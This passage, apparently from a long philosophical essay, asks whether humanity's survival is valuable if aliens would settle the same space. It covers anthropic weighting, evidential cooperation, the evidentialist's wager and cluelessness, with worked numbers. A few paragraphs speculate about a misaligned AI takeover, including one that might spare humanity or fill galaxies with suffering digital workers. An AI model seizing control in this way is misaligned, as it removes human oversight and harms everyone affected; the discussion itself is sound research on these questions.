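If we count only ourselves, r is (5 × 0.9)/55, or about 8%. If we count every copy, r is (5,000 × 0.9)/5,050, or about 89%. We give the crowded universe more weight in the second case because a thousand copies of us would be making the same choice there, but we are no more confident that the universe is crowded.

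As with SIA, the empty sky limits this effect, because extremely crowded universes contain few copies of us who see no aliens.

### Riché's estimates of r

Riché applies this weighting to the two main models of how common civilisations are. Under pure CDT, the universes where we are alone dominate, because our descendants would settle the most territory there. Riché gives only upper limits for r in this case, 1% with the 2019 model's starting assumptions and 50% with Cook's. Once exact copies count, r is 64% on the 2019 model, which Riché considers conservative, and 84% on Cook's, which is Riché's best guess. The 84% is less precise than it looks because it comes from measuring areas on one of Cook's published graphs.

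The gap between these figures depends on anthropic assumptions as well as on the choice between CDT and EDT. As Armstrong notes, an evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal reasoner who uses SIA. In the example above, a causal reasoner who accepts SIA thinks a crowded universe is a thousand times as likely as a sparse one. They have a tenth as much territory at stake there, so they give it a hundred times the weight, just as if they had counted copies. The low values of r therefore apply only to people who reject both SIA and EDT. Carlsmith (2022) argues in *A Stranger Priority?* that SIA is the better rule, and anyone who agrees can reach 64% without acausal reasoning. But someone who accepts both SIA and EDT has to avoid counting the copies twice.

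The calculation also assumes that the universe is large enough to contain copies of us, that value grows in proportion to territory, and that we have as much influence over the future in a crowded universe as in a sparse one. Whether value adds up matters a lot. With Cook's main prior, someone who adds up welfare should give only 0.2% of the weight to our being alone in the observable universe, while someone who averages it should give 89%. A high risk of war between civilisations would also shift weight towards empty universes, because war would destroy much of the territory in crowded ones. The value of r is somewhat too high if stars burn out before the next settlers arrive.

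Counting copies lowers D, but not below zero unless aliens are better than us. In the example, if h and a are both 1, counting every copy instead of only ourselves raises the value of preventing extinction from 50.5 units to 550. It raises the territory whose quality we could improve much more, from 55 units to 5,050. If aliens would do 20% better than us, preventing extinction is worth +49.6 when we count only ourselves and −350 when we count every copy. So a modest doubt about whether we are better than aliens matters far more to someone who counts copies.

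### When neighbours make the same choice

Copies that never meet can't take each other's territory, but similar civilisations within reach of each other can. Suppose we have one neighbour with as much territory as us, and that if either civilisation dies out, the other takes a share r of what it would have settled. Our survival is then worth h − r·a per unit, and theirs is worth a − r·h. If our decision to reduce risk is a reliable sign that they will do the same, an evidential reasoner should add the two:

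**(h − r·a) + (a − r·h) = (1 − r)(h + a)**

The table shows what this does when h is 1 and r is 0.84.

| Neighbour's value per unit (a) | Our survival alone | Their survival alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | −0.09 | +0.46 | +0.37 |
| 1 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.32 |
| 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.34 | +0.24 |
| −2 | +2.68 | −2.84 | −0.16 |

The neighbouring civilisation's survival displaces us, which cancels whatever we gain or lose by displacing it. The remaining value is the amount of space that would otherwise have stayed empty, multiplied by the combined value that the two civilisations would produce there. Because our decision to survive is also evidence that the aliens will survive, it is worth more if they are better than us, less but still positive if they are somewhat worse, and negative if they are terrible.

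The correlation needn't be perfect. In the first row, our choice only has to count for a fifth as much as a guarantee of theirs to cancel the 0.09, because 0.2 × 0.46 is about 0.09. But correlation doesn't make the work more efficient, since the neighbour has to make an effort too. Suppose each civilisation has a 50% chance of survival and can raise it to 60%. If one of them acts, the chance that at least one survives rises from 75% to 80%. If both act, it rises to 84%, so doubling the effort increases the gain from 5 percentage points to only 9.

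Correlation with our neighbours is much harder to show than correlation with exact copies. Cook cites an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that the nearest identical copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away, far beyond anywhere our descendants could go. Neighbours would be different species with different histories. Riché thinks we might still be correlated with the small groups who shape each civilisation's future, because similar pressures select those groups everywhere.

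Riché argues that this would raise r above 84%, since it gives more weight to crowded universes. It also makes the civilisations that would replace us part of the group whose choice we are considering. If they neglect their risks whenever we do, we can rely on them less to replace us, so Riché defines a separate measure for what a correlated group should do together. On balance, broad correlation may therefore strengthen the case for survival, even though it makes each civilisation more replaceable.

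### Cooperation with civilisations we will never meet

Correlation could also let civilisations help each other across any distance. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, which means cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma because your opponent reasons as you do. If we care about what happens in distant civilisations, we can take their inhabitants' values into account here, which makes it more likely that they take ours into account there. People now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

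In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) illustrate it with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for their own values or generate $3 to be split equally among all agents' values. Your choice raises the chance that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if they share your values and by 0.001 if they don't. If you take the dollar, your values gain about $21 in expectation, mostly from like-minded agents who do the same. If you share, they gain about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values.

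In ECL, agents don't have to repay whoever helped them. A can help B, who helps C, who helps A, as long as each expects the others to reason the same way. Acausal trade in the narrower sense is more like a contract in which each party predicts what the other would do and helps only if the other would help in return. In *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a companion set of answers to objections, Nguyen and Aldred note that such traders usually want to verify that their partner is cooperating, which isn't necessary in ECL.

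Agents who want to cooperate still need to know what counts as a fair compromise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, suggests that they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains. It favours a deal that gives two parties gains of 3 and 4 over one that gives them 1 and 8, because the product is 12 rather than 8. Treutlein shows that this solution can be an equilibrium when each agent treats their own choice as evidence about the others' choices, and that the gains shrink as agents become less confident that the others exist.

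The main dispute is about how much evidence our choices give us about agents who don't share our values. In Nguyen and Aldred's example, sharing stops being worthwhile if your influence over them is less than about a third of your influence over like-minded agents. Nguyen thinks the real ratio is high enough. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values, in which case ECL gives humans little guidance. Jim Buhler defends a similar conclusion in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden (2023) guesses that the ratio is at least 10% for humans with different values, which could still be too low for cooperation in the example. DiGiovanni's doubt seems reasonable because values influence which arguments people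 find persuasive, but nobody has measured such a ratio.

### What cooperation does to the value of survival

If ECL works, one reason to want humanity to survive is that our descendants could take part in it. They would know more than we do about which values exist elsewhere, and they would decide what to do with space. But aliens who settled our territory could take part as well. Suppose such bargains add 10% to the value a civilisation produces, h and a are otherwise both 1, and r is 0.84. Then D rises from 0.16 to 0.26 if only our descendants take part, falls to about 0.08 if only the aliens do, and is about 0.18 if both do. So the chance to cooperate hardly changes D unless one side is much better at it, and we have no good reason to think that we would be.

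A misaligned AI might be better at it than either. Finnveden suggests that an AI that accepted ECL might spare humanity and leave us a solar system if some distant agents specifically wanted civilisations like ours to survive. This raises m and slightly weakens the case for preventing a takeover. Humans could also handle these bargains badly. Someone who follows EDT can influence only what they haven't yet learned, so a civilisation that learns too much too early may lose its bargaining power. It may also regret commitments it rushes into.

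Cooperation also requires us to give some weight to what others want. Finnveden concludes that we should therefore put slightly less priority on extinction risks other than AI, since aliens would value the space we left. In Finnveden's 2019 model, aliens would never reach about a third of our territory. There may also be only a one in three chance that intelligence fails to evolve again on Earth, so if we die out, about a tenth of the territory would stay empty in expectation. If ECL took us from caring nothing about alien values to caring about them as much as our own, the value of preventing extinction would therefore fall by a factor of about ten at most.

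Finnveden would be surprised if ECL justified giving random alien values more than half the weight of our own. At half weight, preventing extinction keeps 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or about 55%, of its original value. The reduction is smaller for someone who already counts the welfare of aliens impartially, because their original estimate already includes much of that weight. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* examines a stronger idea from Bostrom, that the preferences of advanced civilisations might set norms that we and our AIs should follow. This idea rests on assumptions about what aliens want and how similarly they think, which the article argues need better support.

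The same argument gives us a reason to care about what distant misaligned AIs want, and so to worry a little less about an AI takeover. Finnveden considers this more speculative, because AIs probably have less in common with us than evolved aliens do and face different decisions. If it holds, takeover and extinction both become less important, and their relative importance changes less than the importance of each.

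Cooperation could have a larger effect by giving more weight to suffering. Many civilisations may object to suffering but have very different ideas of a good future. Finnveden considers a case in which ten times as many agents share our view of suffering as share our view of what is good, but those who share our view of suffering are on average half as correlated with us. Preventing suffering would then matter five times as much relative to creating good. In the earlier illustration, where h was 1.8 − 1.2w, raising w from 1 to 5 changes h from +0.6 to −4.2. Finnveden has thought less about this implication than about the others, and it depends on guesses about alien values. It could still flip the sign of h, whereas the rest of ECL mostly makes survival somewhat less valuable.

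### A wager on evidential reasoning

Acausal considerations may matter even to someone who thinks CDT is probably right. In *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruist with this view should usually follow EDT anyway. In their example, one box contains a dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second box contains ten doses if a predictor with 99% accuracy expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, taking only the second box is worth 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both is better by exactly one life.

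With only a 1% credence in EDT, you would take both boxes, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. But each correlated agent who faces the same choice raises the stakes under EDT and not under CDT. If your choice makes each of them 1% more likely to choose as you do, 1,025 of them are enough for you to take only one box. MacAskill and colleagues think there could easily be that many, since Bostrom estimates that 10^16 people could yet live on Earth alone. But anyone who lives after the dangerous period won't have to decide whether to reduce existential risk. Those future people are therefore less relevant here, and a wager about survival has to rely on correlated agents in other civilisations.

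In the two-universe example, a 1% credence in EDT raises r from 8% under pure CDT to 47%. The sparse universe keeps its weight of 50, while the crowded one gets 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 5,000, or about 55. With a million copies in the crowded universe, r would be close to 90%.

The wager depends on hedging between decision theories according to the stakes under each. If taking one box gave people strong evidence of saving a million lives, while taking both caused them to get a stick of gum, most would give up the gum even if they favoured CDT. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Buying it seems sensible when lives depend on the answer, although someone certain of either theory would save the money and act.

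MacAskill and colleagues admit that hedging leads to a regress. If you should be uncertain between decision theories, you should also be uncertain about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. You might also give some credence to the view that you should follow the theory you find most plausible. They assume that someone will solve this, so they claim only that an altruist who ought to hedge should generally do what EDT recommends.

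Another objection is that comparing the theories by the number of lives at stake guarantees that EDT wins. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of an evil twin who faces the same choice with half as much money and always gives it to a cause that undoes your good work. Your twin's matching choice cancels half of what you achieve, so there is less at stake under EDT. In the case of survival, the evil twins are cruel civilisations that reason about risk as we do. If they outweigh the decent ones, the wager still favours following EDT, but EDT then recommends against survival.

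Some critics reject EDT because of cases where it seems plainly wrong. Suppose a perfect predictor sends you a letter only if exactly one of these is true: your house has termites, or you will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter. Once you have the letter, paying would prove that you have no termites, so under EDT you should pay. But paying does nothing about termites, and a habit of paying only brings you more letters. This is a good reason to doubt EDT, but it may not defeat the wager. Under functional decision theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of the reasoning you share with others. You should then refuse to pay, but you should still take your copies' choices into account, and MacAskill and colleagues' argument works under this theory too.

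### If most copies are in simulations

So far, we have assumed that every copy of us lives in a civilisation that might spread through space. But advanced civilisations might simulate their own past or the early histories of others. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Bostrom's estimate that the resources of our supercluster of galaxies could simulate 10^29 human lives per second, while only about 10^11 people have ever lived. If even a tiny fraction of those resources went into such simulations, most people with experiences like ours would be in them.

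If a simulation runs only briefly, nothing its inhabitants do affects the distant future. Tomasik argues that this weakens the case for focusing on the far future, and that a bigger future doesn't restore it. Suppose a surviving civilisation will contain 10^30 lives, and one life in a trillion replays someone in your position. There are then 10^18 simulated copies of you for every real one, so the future contains a trillion lives per copy. A future a thousand times larger would also contain a thousand times as many copies, so there would still be a trillion lives per copy.

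Cook ignores simulated copies and counts only copies in civilisations that go on to expand, on the assumption that their influence outweighs everything else. This assumption is plausible if the effects of our choices last for billions of years, but much less plausible if they fade within a few centuries. Simulated copies don't change the sign of D, but they make it less important compared with helping people now, which benefits someone in every copy's world, provided that simulated people can feel.

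### If the totals are infinite

In an infinite universe, infinitely many copies of us make the same choice. If they all work to survive, the universe contains infinite good and, probably, infinite bad. The same is true if none of them do, so we can't tell which outcome is better by adding up welfare. SIA also fails when the expected number of observers is infinite. Armstrong points out that ADT still works if there is a limit to how much value an outcome can have, but an impartial view that adds up welfare has no such limit.

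MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule called Expected Catching Up, which compares the expected value of two actions within ever larger spheres centred on the agent. An action is better if its expected value is higher in every sphere beyond a certain size. If the survival of each copy has positive value and copies are spread evenly through space, the advantage of survival grows with the size of the sphere. The rule therefore preserves whatever sign D has in a finite universe, and it makes the wager for EDT as strong as it could be.

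The verdict, however, depends on where people are. Suppose an action benefits infinitely many people and harms infinitely many others by the same amount. The action counts as good if those who benefit are packed twice as densely as those it harms. But if we rearrange the same people so that those harmed are packed more densely, it counts as bad, though nobody's welfare has changed. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, on which two worlds with the same people at the same levels of welfare are equally good. The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that anyone who accepts this principle and some other plausible assumptions must also accept that many infinite worlds can't be compared.

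A universe where all our copies survive might then be neither better than, worse than, nor as good as one where they all die out. A causal reasoner may avoid this problem because their choice affects only a finite region, where they can compare outcomes. Carlsmith thinks that infinities ruin the hope of a simple utilitarianism and challenge the intuitions behind longtermism. Cook notes that some proposed solutions resemble averaging more than adding. Averaging would shift most of the weight back to universes where we are alone, in which r is low and survival matters most. But even someone who averages might have to act as if other civilisations exist, if the gains from trading with them were large enough.

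## Allowing for factors nobody has thought of

A hundred years ago, nobody asking whether humanity's survival was good would have considered correlated copies, simulated ancestors or bargains with distant civilisations. Our list may also be missing considerations that matter as much. Any such considerations belong in X, the last term of the formula for D.

Leaving X out because we have no estimate for it means setting it to zero, which is itself an estimate and needs a reason. How much this matters depends on the other terms. In an otherwise empty universe, the unknown factors would have to do as much harm as the human future does good to change the sign. In the crowded universe where D was only 0.16, an X of −0.2 would be enough. People have already found considerations larger than that, such as the possibility that others would replace us.

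### Considerations that change the answer

In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom compares the problem to hiking with a map and compass. A hiker might work out how much water to pour away, or adjust the route by a few degrees, and then notice that the compass needle has come loose, which makes the earlier calculations useless. A crucial consideration is one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts rather than refine them. For a utilitarian, it radically changes the expected value of some broad goal, such as preventing extinction.

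Bostrom calls a series of crucial considerations that point in opposite directions a deliberation ladder. One example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. It could bring better medicine and cleaner energy, so we should fund it. It could also give armies and terrorists new weapons of mass destruction, so we shouldn't. But someone will probably develop it anyway, and it would be better if responsible people got there first. If they are already ahead, more money only leaves less time to prepare. Then again, serious preparation may begin only when a large project does, and a project that starts early will take longer, so an early start might leave more time to prepare. However, it would be safer to develop superintelligence first, since that could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round. Finally, people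 who oppose the funding will antagonise the scientists they need to work with, which is a reason not to oppose it. The advice has changed direction six times, and Bostrom sees no clear reason to think the ladder ends there.

The case for preventing extinction has a ladder of its own.

| Consideration | Effect on the apparent value of preventing extinction |
|---|---|
| Extinction would also prevent all later generations (Parfit, 1984) | Raises it enormously |
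| Those generations may contain more suffering than happiness | Makes it negative for many people who give priority to suffering |
| They might relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe | Makes it positive again for some of those people |
| Another civilisation might use the same space | Shrinks it, and makes it negative if that civilisation would do enough better |
| Our choice is evidence about what our copies choose | Multiplies the stakes, but gives more weight to universes where others would replace us |
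| Most of our copies may live in short simulations | Shrinks it compared with helping people now |

Practical judgements have changed too. In the same talk, Bostrom said that faster growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, looked "robustly good". In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in a fraud that badly damaged the movement's reputation. The growth may still have been good overall, but the episode shows how easily a careful person can overlook something important.

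Bostrom suggests several reasons why people who try to improve the whole future run into so many crucial considerations. Billions of people have tried to live a good life and learned from the results what works, but nobody has such experience with civilisations that last for billions of years. The goal is also hard to make sense of, for example if the universe is infinite. We may be living near a turning point in history, close enough to begin to see what will shape the future but too far away to see it clearly. We may also have only recently acquired the intellectual tools for finding these considerations, in which case we should expect to find more.

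### Two kinds of unawareness

The philosopher Joe Roussos presented unawareness as a problem for longtermists in a 2021 talk. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025) develops the problem at length. Part of the problem is that we have never conceived of some outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. They would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution, and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force.

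We can group everything we haven't thought of into one hypothesis, the catch-all, and give it a probability. Greaves and MacAskill suggest treating it much like any other uncertain possibility. But to calculate an expected value, we also need to estimate how good or bad the world would be if the catch-all were true, and how much our action would change that. It is hard to see what we could base those estimates on.

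We are also unaware in a less obvious way, because we describe the outcomes we do think of too coarsely to value them. "A misaligned AI takes over" covers, for example, an AI that fills space with paperclips and one that leaves humans 1% of space. DiGiovanni points out that one reasonable person could give these versions weights of 80% and 20%, and another could reverse the weights. The description also covers an AI whose galaxies are full of suffering digital workers. If that future is worth −0.5 per unit and all the other versions are worth about 0, raising its weight from 20% to 80% lowers m from −0.1 to −0.4. That difference is nearly twice the 0.16 that preventing extinction was worth in the crowded universe.

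We could try to avoid both problems by dividing all possible futures into categories that leave nothing out, using questions such as whether AI is aligned, whether one group holds all the power, and whether digital minds can feel. But ten yes-or-no questions already produce 1,024 categories, each containing many very different worlds. To value a category, we have to imagine specific worlds within it, so each category needs its own small catch-all for the worlds we haven't imagined.

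All descriptions leave out details, and usually this does no harm. If you bet on a die, you can ignore where on the table it stops, because only the number on top affects the bet. But DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness*, in reply to Greaves and MacAskill, that impartial altruists can't ignore the missing details, because they care about how much welfare there is everywhere, and that depends on those details.

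### Do the unknowns cancel out?

The most common way to deal with X is to assume that the good and bad unknowns are equally likely and equally large, so X is zero in expectation. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, by which you should give two possibilities the same credence if you have no more evidence for one than the other. For example, if you know nothing about a coin, your credence in heads should be one half.

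In *Cluelessness*, Greaves defends this reasoning for the unforeseeable effects of ordinary acts. Suppose you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road. You both arrive everywhere slightly later than you otherwise would have, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who does different things and has different descendants, so your small act changes more and more of history.

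These effects won't cancel out. Suppose your act makes a million independent differences to the world, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. On average, the total will be about 800 units above or below zero, which could easily outweigh the good of helping someone across a road. Greaves therefore accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. But we have no more reason to think that helping leads to the better child than that walking past does. The unforeseeable effects of the two acts therefore have the same expected value, and we can decide by the effects we foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

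A well-known flaw of the principle of indifference is that its answer can depend on how we divide the possibilities. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you could give a credence of 1/2 to its being red, because it is either red or not. You could also treat red as one of, say, ten equally likely colours and give it a credence of 1/10. Similarly, dividing the possibilities for X into positive and negative suggests even odds. Splitting the negative case into extra suffering and lost opportunities suggests odds of two to one against X being positive. The case of the two children largely avoids this flaw, because each possibility has a counterpart in which the two children are swapped.

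Greaves contrasts this with complex cluelessness. In such cases, we have some reasons to think one action's unforeseeable effects will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. The principle of indifference doesn't apply because the evidence isn't symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

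If the distinction holds, reducing existential risk is mostly on the complex side. Survival, unlike extinction, leaves behind a civilisation that could become extremely powerful. We might expect the unknown effects of such a civilisation to be good on balance, because people who discover new possibilities usually try to use them well. We might also expect them to be bad, because new powers bring new ways to cause suffering by accident, and the people who benefit may not care. These arguments rest on different considerations, so it would be a coincidence if they had exactly the same strength.

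DiGiovanni's main objection to cancellation is that discovering a new factor can upset the balance among those still unknown. Suppose you assume that everything you haven't thought of balances out, and then you learn of a new way your favoured project could do harm. Perhaps harms of this kind are common and you have been overlooking them. Or perhaps you had an unusually thorough critic, and most of the remaining unknowns are benefits. Unless these two considerations happen to be equally strong, the remaining unknowns are no longer balanced. We have already made many discoveries like this, so even if the unknowns were balanced before anyone looked, we can't assume they still are.

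### Do they resemble what we already know?

Another approach is to extrapolate. If most of the considerations we know favour survival, perhaps most of the unknown ones do too. We can adapt Tomasik's example of a street fight to illustrate this. Suppose two gangs are fighting and you can see only part of the street from your window. If you see seven people in red and three in blue, it is sensible to guess that the reds outnumber the blues in the rest of the street too.

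The guess is sensible only if your window shows a fair sample. If the blues are fighting in a dark alley, or their clothes are harder to see at night, the counts of seven and three are much weaker evidence. DiGiovanni argues that the considerations people have noticed are probably a biased sample. People who like to act may more easily think of reasons why acting helps, while people who fear blame may think more often of how it could backfire. Everyone is more likely to notice ideas that are interesting, that their friends discuss, or that happened to become popular early in their community. And none of us can get information about distant parts of the universe, where most of the value may be.

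Not knowing which way the sample leans doesn't justify treating it as fair. That inference repeats the argument for cancellation, applied to biases instead of effects. We have reasons to think the sample is too favourable to survival and different reasons to think it is too unfavourable, and nothing guarantees that they balance.

### An example with six considerations

Suppose a reader has found five considerations about survival, each worth one unit. Four are favourable and one is unfavourable, so the total is +3. The reader then learns of a sixth, which has no weight of its own but reverses two of the favourable ones. For instance, the reader might have counted future wealth and future technology as benefits, then learned that both would mostly be used to expand factory farming. Two considerations now favour survival and three oppose it, so the total is −1.

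Suppose also that ten considerations remain undiscovered, again worth one unit each. To estimate how many of them are favourable, the reader has to assume something about how considerations are discovered.

| Assumption | Total before the sixth | Hidden ten, after the sixth | Total after the sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unknowns always balance | +3 | 5 for, 5 against | −1 |
| People notice considerations at random | +9 | 4 for, 6 against | −3 |
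| People notice favourable ones three times as easily | +4.4 | 1.8 for, 8.2 against | −7.4 |
| People notice unfavourable ones three times as easily | +11.5 | 6.7 for, 3.3 against | +2.3 |

If people notice considerations at random, the hidden ones should have the same ratio of favourable to unfavourable as the known ones, two to three. If people notice favourable ones three times as easily, the known ratio overstates the case for survival by a factor of three, and the true ratio is two to nine. If they notice unfavourable ones three times as easily, the true ratio is two to one.

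Before learning the sixth consideration, a reader who checked all four assumptions would have found that survival looked good under each. That agreement was no safeguard against a single discovery that changed the known total. Whether survival looks good or bad now depends on the assumption, and the six considerations don't show which assumption is right.

The remaining unknowns might also be more like the sixth consideration than the first five. Suppose just one consideration remains undiscovered, and it will reverse two of the first five, chosen at random. On average, this moves the total from −1 to −0.2. The reader should then still lean against survival, but by much less than the known considerations suggest. This supports Bostrom's advice that a new argument should usually change our estimates by less than it first seems to warrant, because another may soon follow.

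To estimate how many considerations remain undiscovered, two groups could search separately and compare their lists. If the lists mostly overlapped, we might conclude that few remained. But the people who study this question read each other's work and tend to have similar educations and interests, so their lists might overlap only because they had looked in the same places.

A reader could instead give each assumption a probability and average the totals. With equal probabilities, the average after the sixth consideration is about −2.3. But it becomes positive if the last assumption gets 70% and the others get 10% each. The reader has no evidence that favours one set of probabilities over the other.

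### Does past success carry over?

We might do better by asking which kinds of action have worked for people as ignorant as we are. Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. This person couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons or computers, but they might have guessed that it was important to promote peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone. By our standards, promoting these would have been close to the best they could do. Perhaps the same aims are still among the best for us, even if we can't foresee how they will help.

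The argument has force because it doesn't require us to know anything about the unknowns. But peace and good institutions helped people on Earth over the two centuries after 1800 because people in 1900 and 2000 had much the same needs as people in 1800 and lived in fairly familiar kinds of society. DiGiovanni doubts that we can rely on this when the outcome depends on how superintelligent AIs settle space or on what other civilisations do. The factors that made a strategy succeed on a small scale could even mislead us on a much larger one.

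It also isn't certain that the altruist of 1800 succeeded. The institutions and knowledge that made people richer also made factory farming possible, so whether the altruist did good overall depends on how much farmed animals matter. The answer also changes with the example we choose. Tomasik's altruist would have done well by following broad and sensible aims, but the medieval believer who spread Christianity by force would also have been pursuing an aim that seemed broad and sensible at the time.

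Gregory Lewis points to a more modern record of success: good forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, even when they guess quickly and can't list everything that might affect the outcome. Lewis thinks that guessing in a similar way about which actions are better should be at least slightly better than nothing. DiGiovanni answers that these forecasts are only weak evidence about the far future, and that we have to weigh them against signs that our intuitions track things other than the truth. The forecasts do seem to count for something, but forecasters discover their mistakes within months or years and can correct them, whereas nobody has ever checked a guess about the value of a galactic civilisation.

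### What a defence of cancellation would need

MacAskill accepts what he calls the standard Bayesian response to one kind of cluelessness. Any action might do great harm by changing who is born over the next few thousand years, but it might equally do more good than we expected, so we can go back to what we can estimate. This is Greaves's case of the two children, and the response seems correct there. But it doesn't tell us what to do about unknown factors that systematically favour survival or extinction.

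The AI researcher Nate Soares gives a more general version. If you have no reason to think that future surprises will make an event more or less likely, you should keep your present credence in it. The prospect of surprises should only make you expect that credence to change more in the future.

This defence can also answer the objection that discoveries break the symmetry. Suppose you think the next consideration is equally likely to raise or lower your estimate of D by 0.3. Your estimate will change once you learn it, but you have no reason to change it today. Similarly, your credence in heads will change once you see how a coin landed, but that doesn't make one half wrong before the toss. If you could predict that you would become more pessimistic, you should be more pessimistic already. So even if a future discovery would break the symmetry, that doesn't by itself show that it is a mistake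 to assume symmetry now.

DiGiovanni therefore also needs to claim that past discoveries have left us with unbalanced evidence. One reader, Robi Rahman, welcomed this claim because if we have information about which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and stop being clueless. DiGiovanni replied that we do have information, but it points in several directions and the right overall correction is unclear.

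Defending the claim that unknown factors cancel out requires showing that what we know about them is symmetrical, so that every reason to expect hidden benefits from survival is matched by an equally strong reason to expect hidden harms. This symmetry is plausible for an action's effects on the weather or on which children are born, but nobody has shown it for the effects of a civilisation that spreads across galaxies.

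Even if a rational person must always have a single best estimate, however unclear the evidence, that wouldn't justify assuming that the unknown factors cancel out. The reader with six considerations would have to make a best guess about how people discover considerations, and it would be a coincidence if that guess put the value of the unknowns at exactly zero.

Richard Ngo makes a broader reply, that DiGiovanni's argument proves too much. We face unknown factors in everyday decisions too, and we don't conclude that we are clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that unawareness matters only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. When you decide whether to eat a sandwich, any sensible choice gives the same answer. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where our understanding becomes too coarse for us to trust a best guess. That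 is a fair criticism, but some cases can still be clear when the boundary is vague. The reader's problem after the sixth consideration is much more sensitive to arbitrary choices than the decision about the sandwich.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that a question can be very hard without being beyond all reasonable judgement, and that it is far too early to stop enquiring. DiGiovanni's position also leaves room for enquiry. He thinks much more evidence and better models could plausibly let us compare some actions, and claims only that we probably can't do so now. In August 2026, a competition for critiques of his argument drew 76 essays. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning entries but hadn't significantly changed their minds (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

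DiGiovanni suggests that researchers could compare fields where crucial considerations have turned up often with fields where they have turned up rarely, to find out which forecasting methods stay most accurate as such surprises become more frequent. This could show whether early considerations in those fields tended to be too favourable or too unfavourable, which is the kind of evidence the reader with six considerations lacks. We would still have to judge whether findings from fields where people eventually learned the answer apply to one where they may never learn it.

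## Combining the factors into one judgement

Even if we leave out the unknown factors and the effects that civilisations have on each other, so that E and X are both zero, the remaining terms, h and r·a, may not give D a clear sign. Suppose someone expects a fairly good human future and sets h to 0.5. They accept Riché's best guess of 0.84 for r, but can't decide how well other civilisations would do. They find any value of a reasonable from −0.2, where alien societies would contain slightly more suffering than happiness, to 1, where aliens would do twice as well as us.

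D is then 0.5 − 0.84a, which ranges from −0.34 to +0.67. Survival is good if a is below about 0.6 and bad if a is above that.

Suppose this person learns that survival has a benefit worth 0.1 per unit, whatever aliens are like. D would then range from −0.24 to +0.77, which still includes zero. The benefit would have to exceed 0.34, about two thirds of the value of the human future, to make D positive across the whole range.

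The example leaves out much of the uncertainty. If conflict and rescue could add or subtract 0.2, D would range from −0.54 to +0.87, and h may not be positive. But the example also assumes a crowded universe. Someone who thinks we are probably alone and sets r to 0.04 gets a D between 0.46 and 0.51, and hardly needs to know what aliens are like. As long as a is at most 1, D stays positive for any r below 0.5. Such a person could doubt the sign of D only because of h, E or X.

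### Three ways to reach a verdict

We could pick a best guess for a and calculate D. Someone who follows the mediocrity principle sets a equal to h, at 0.5, and gets a D of +0.08. Someone who suspects that older civilisations are a little wiser might choose 0.65 and get −0.05. We could also treat every value in the range as equally likely, which gives a mean of 0.4 for a and a D of +0.16. Or we could keep the whole range and judge survival to be better only if it is better for every value of a.

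| Treatment | D | D with the extra 0.1 | Verdict on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, a = 0.5 | +0.08 | +0.18 | Good both times |
| Best guess, a = 0.65 | −0.05 | +0.05 | Bad, then good |
| Even average over the range | +0.16 | +0.26 | Good both times |
| Unanimity across the range | −0.34 to +0.67 | −0.24 to +0.77 | None either time |

The even average is less impartial than it looks, because it depends on where the range ends, which nobody knows exactly. If *a* might be as high as 1.4, the average *D* drops just below zero. In the online exchange *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, a critic imagines a forecaster who gives only a range of 10% to 40%. The critic would weigh both ends equally and use 25%. The other participant replied that this sounds like an objection to imprecise credences rather than to the unanimity rule. That seems right, because anyone willing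 to average the range has a precise credence.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019, published in a philosophy journal in 2021) sets out the unanimity rule, or maximality, in full. Besides the condition for preferring an option, the rule has one for indifference, which requires every member to give the two options exactly the same value. If neither condition is met, you have no preference and may choose either option.

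Mogensen insists only that no rival to this rule is clearly better, not that the rule is correct. One rival judges each option by its lowest expected value across the members. In the example, survival has a value of 0.5 for every member, while the lowest value for extinction is 0.84 × −0.2, or −0.17, so the rule favours survival. But if h were −0.2 for a single member, the rule would favour extinction, however high the expected value of the human future was for the other members. Mogensen thinks such pessimism may be rationally permitted but surely isn't required.

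### Why indeterminate differs from 50%

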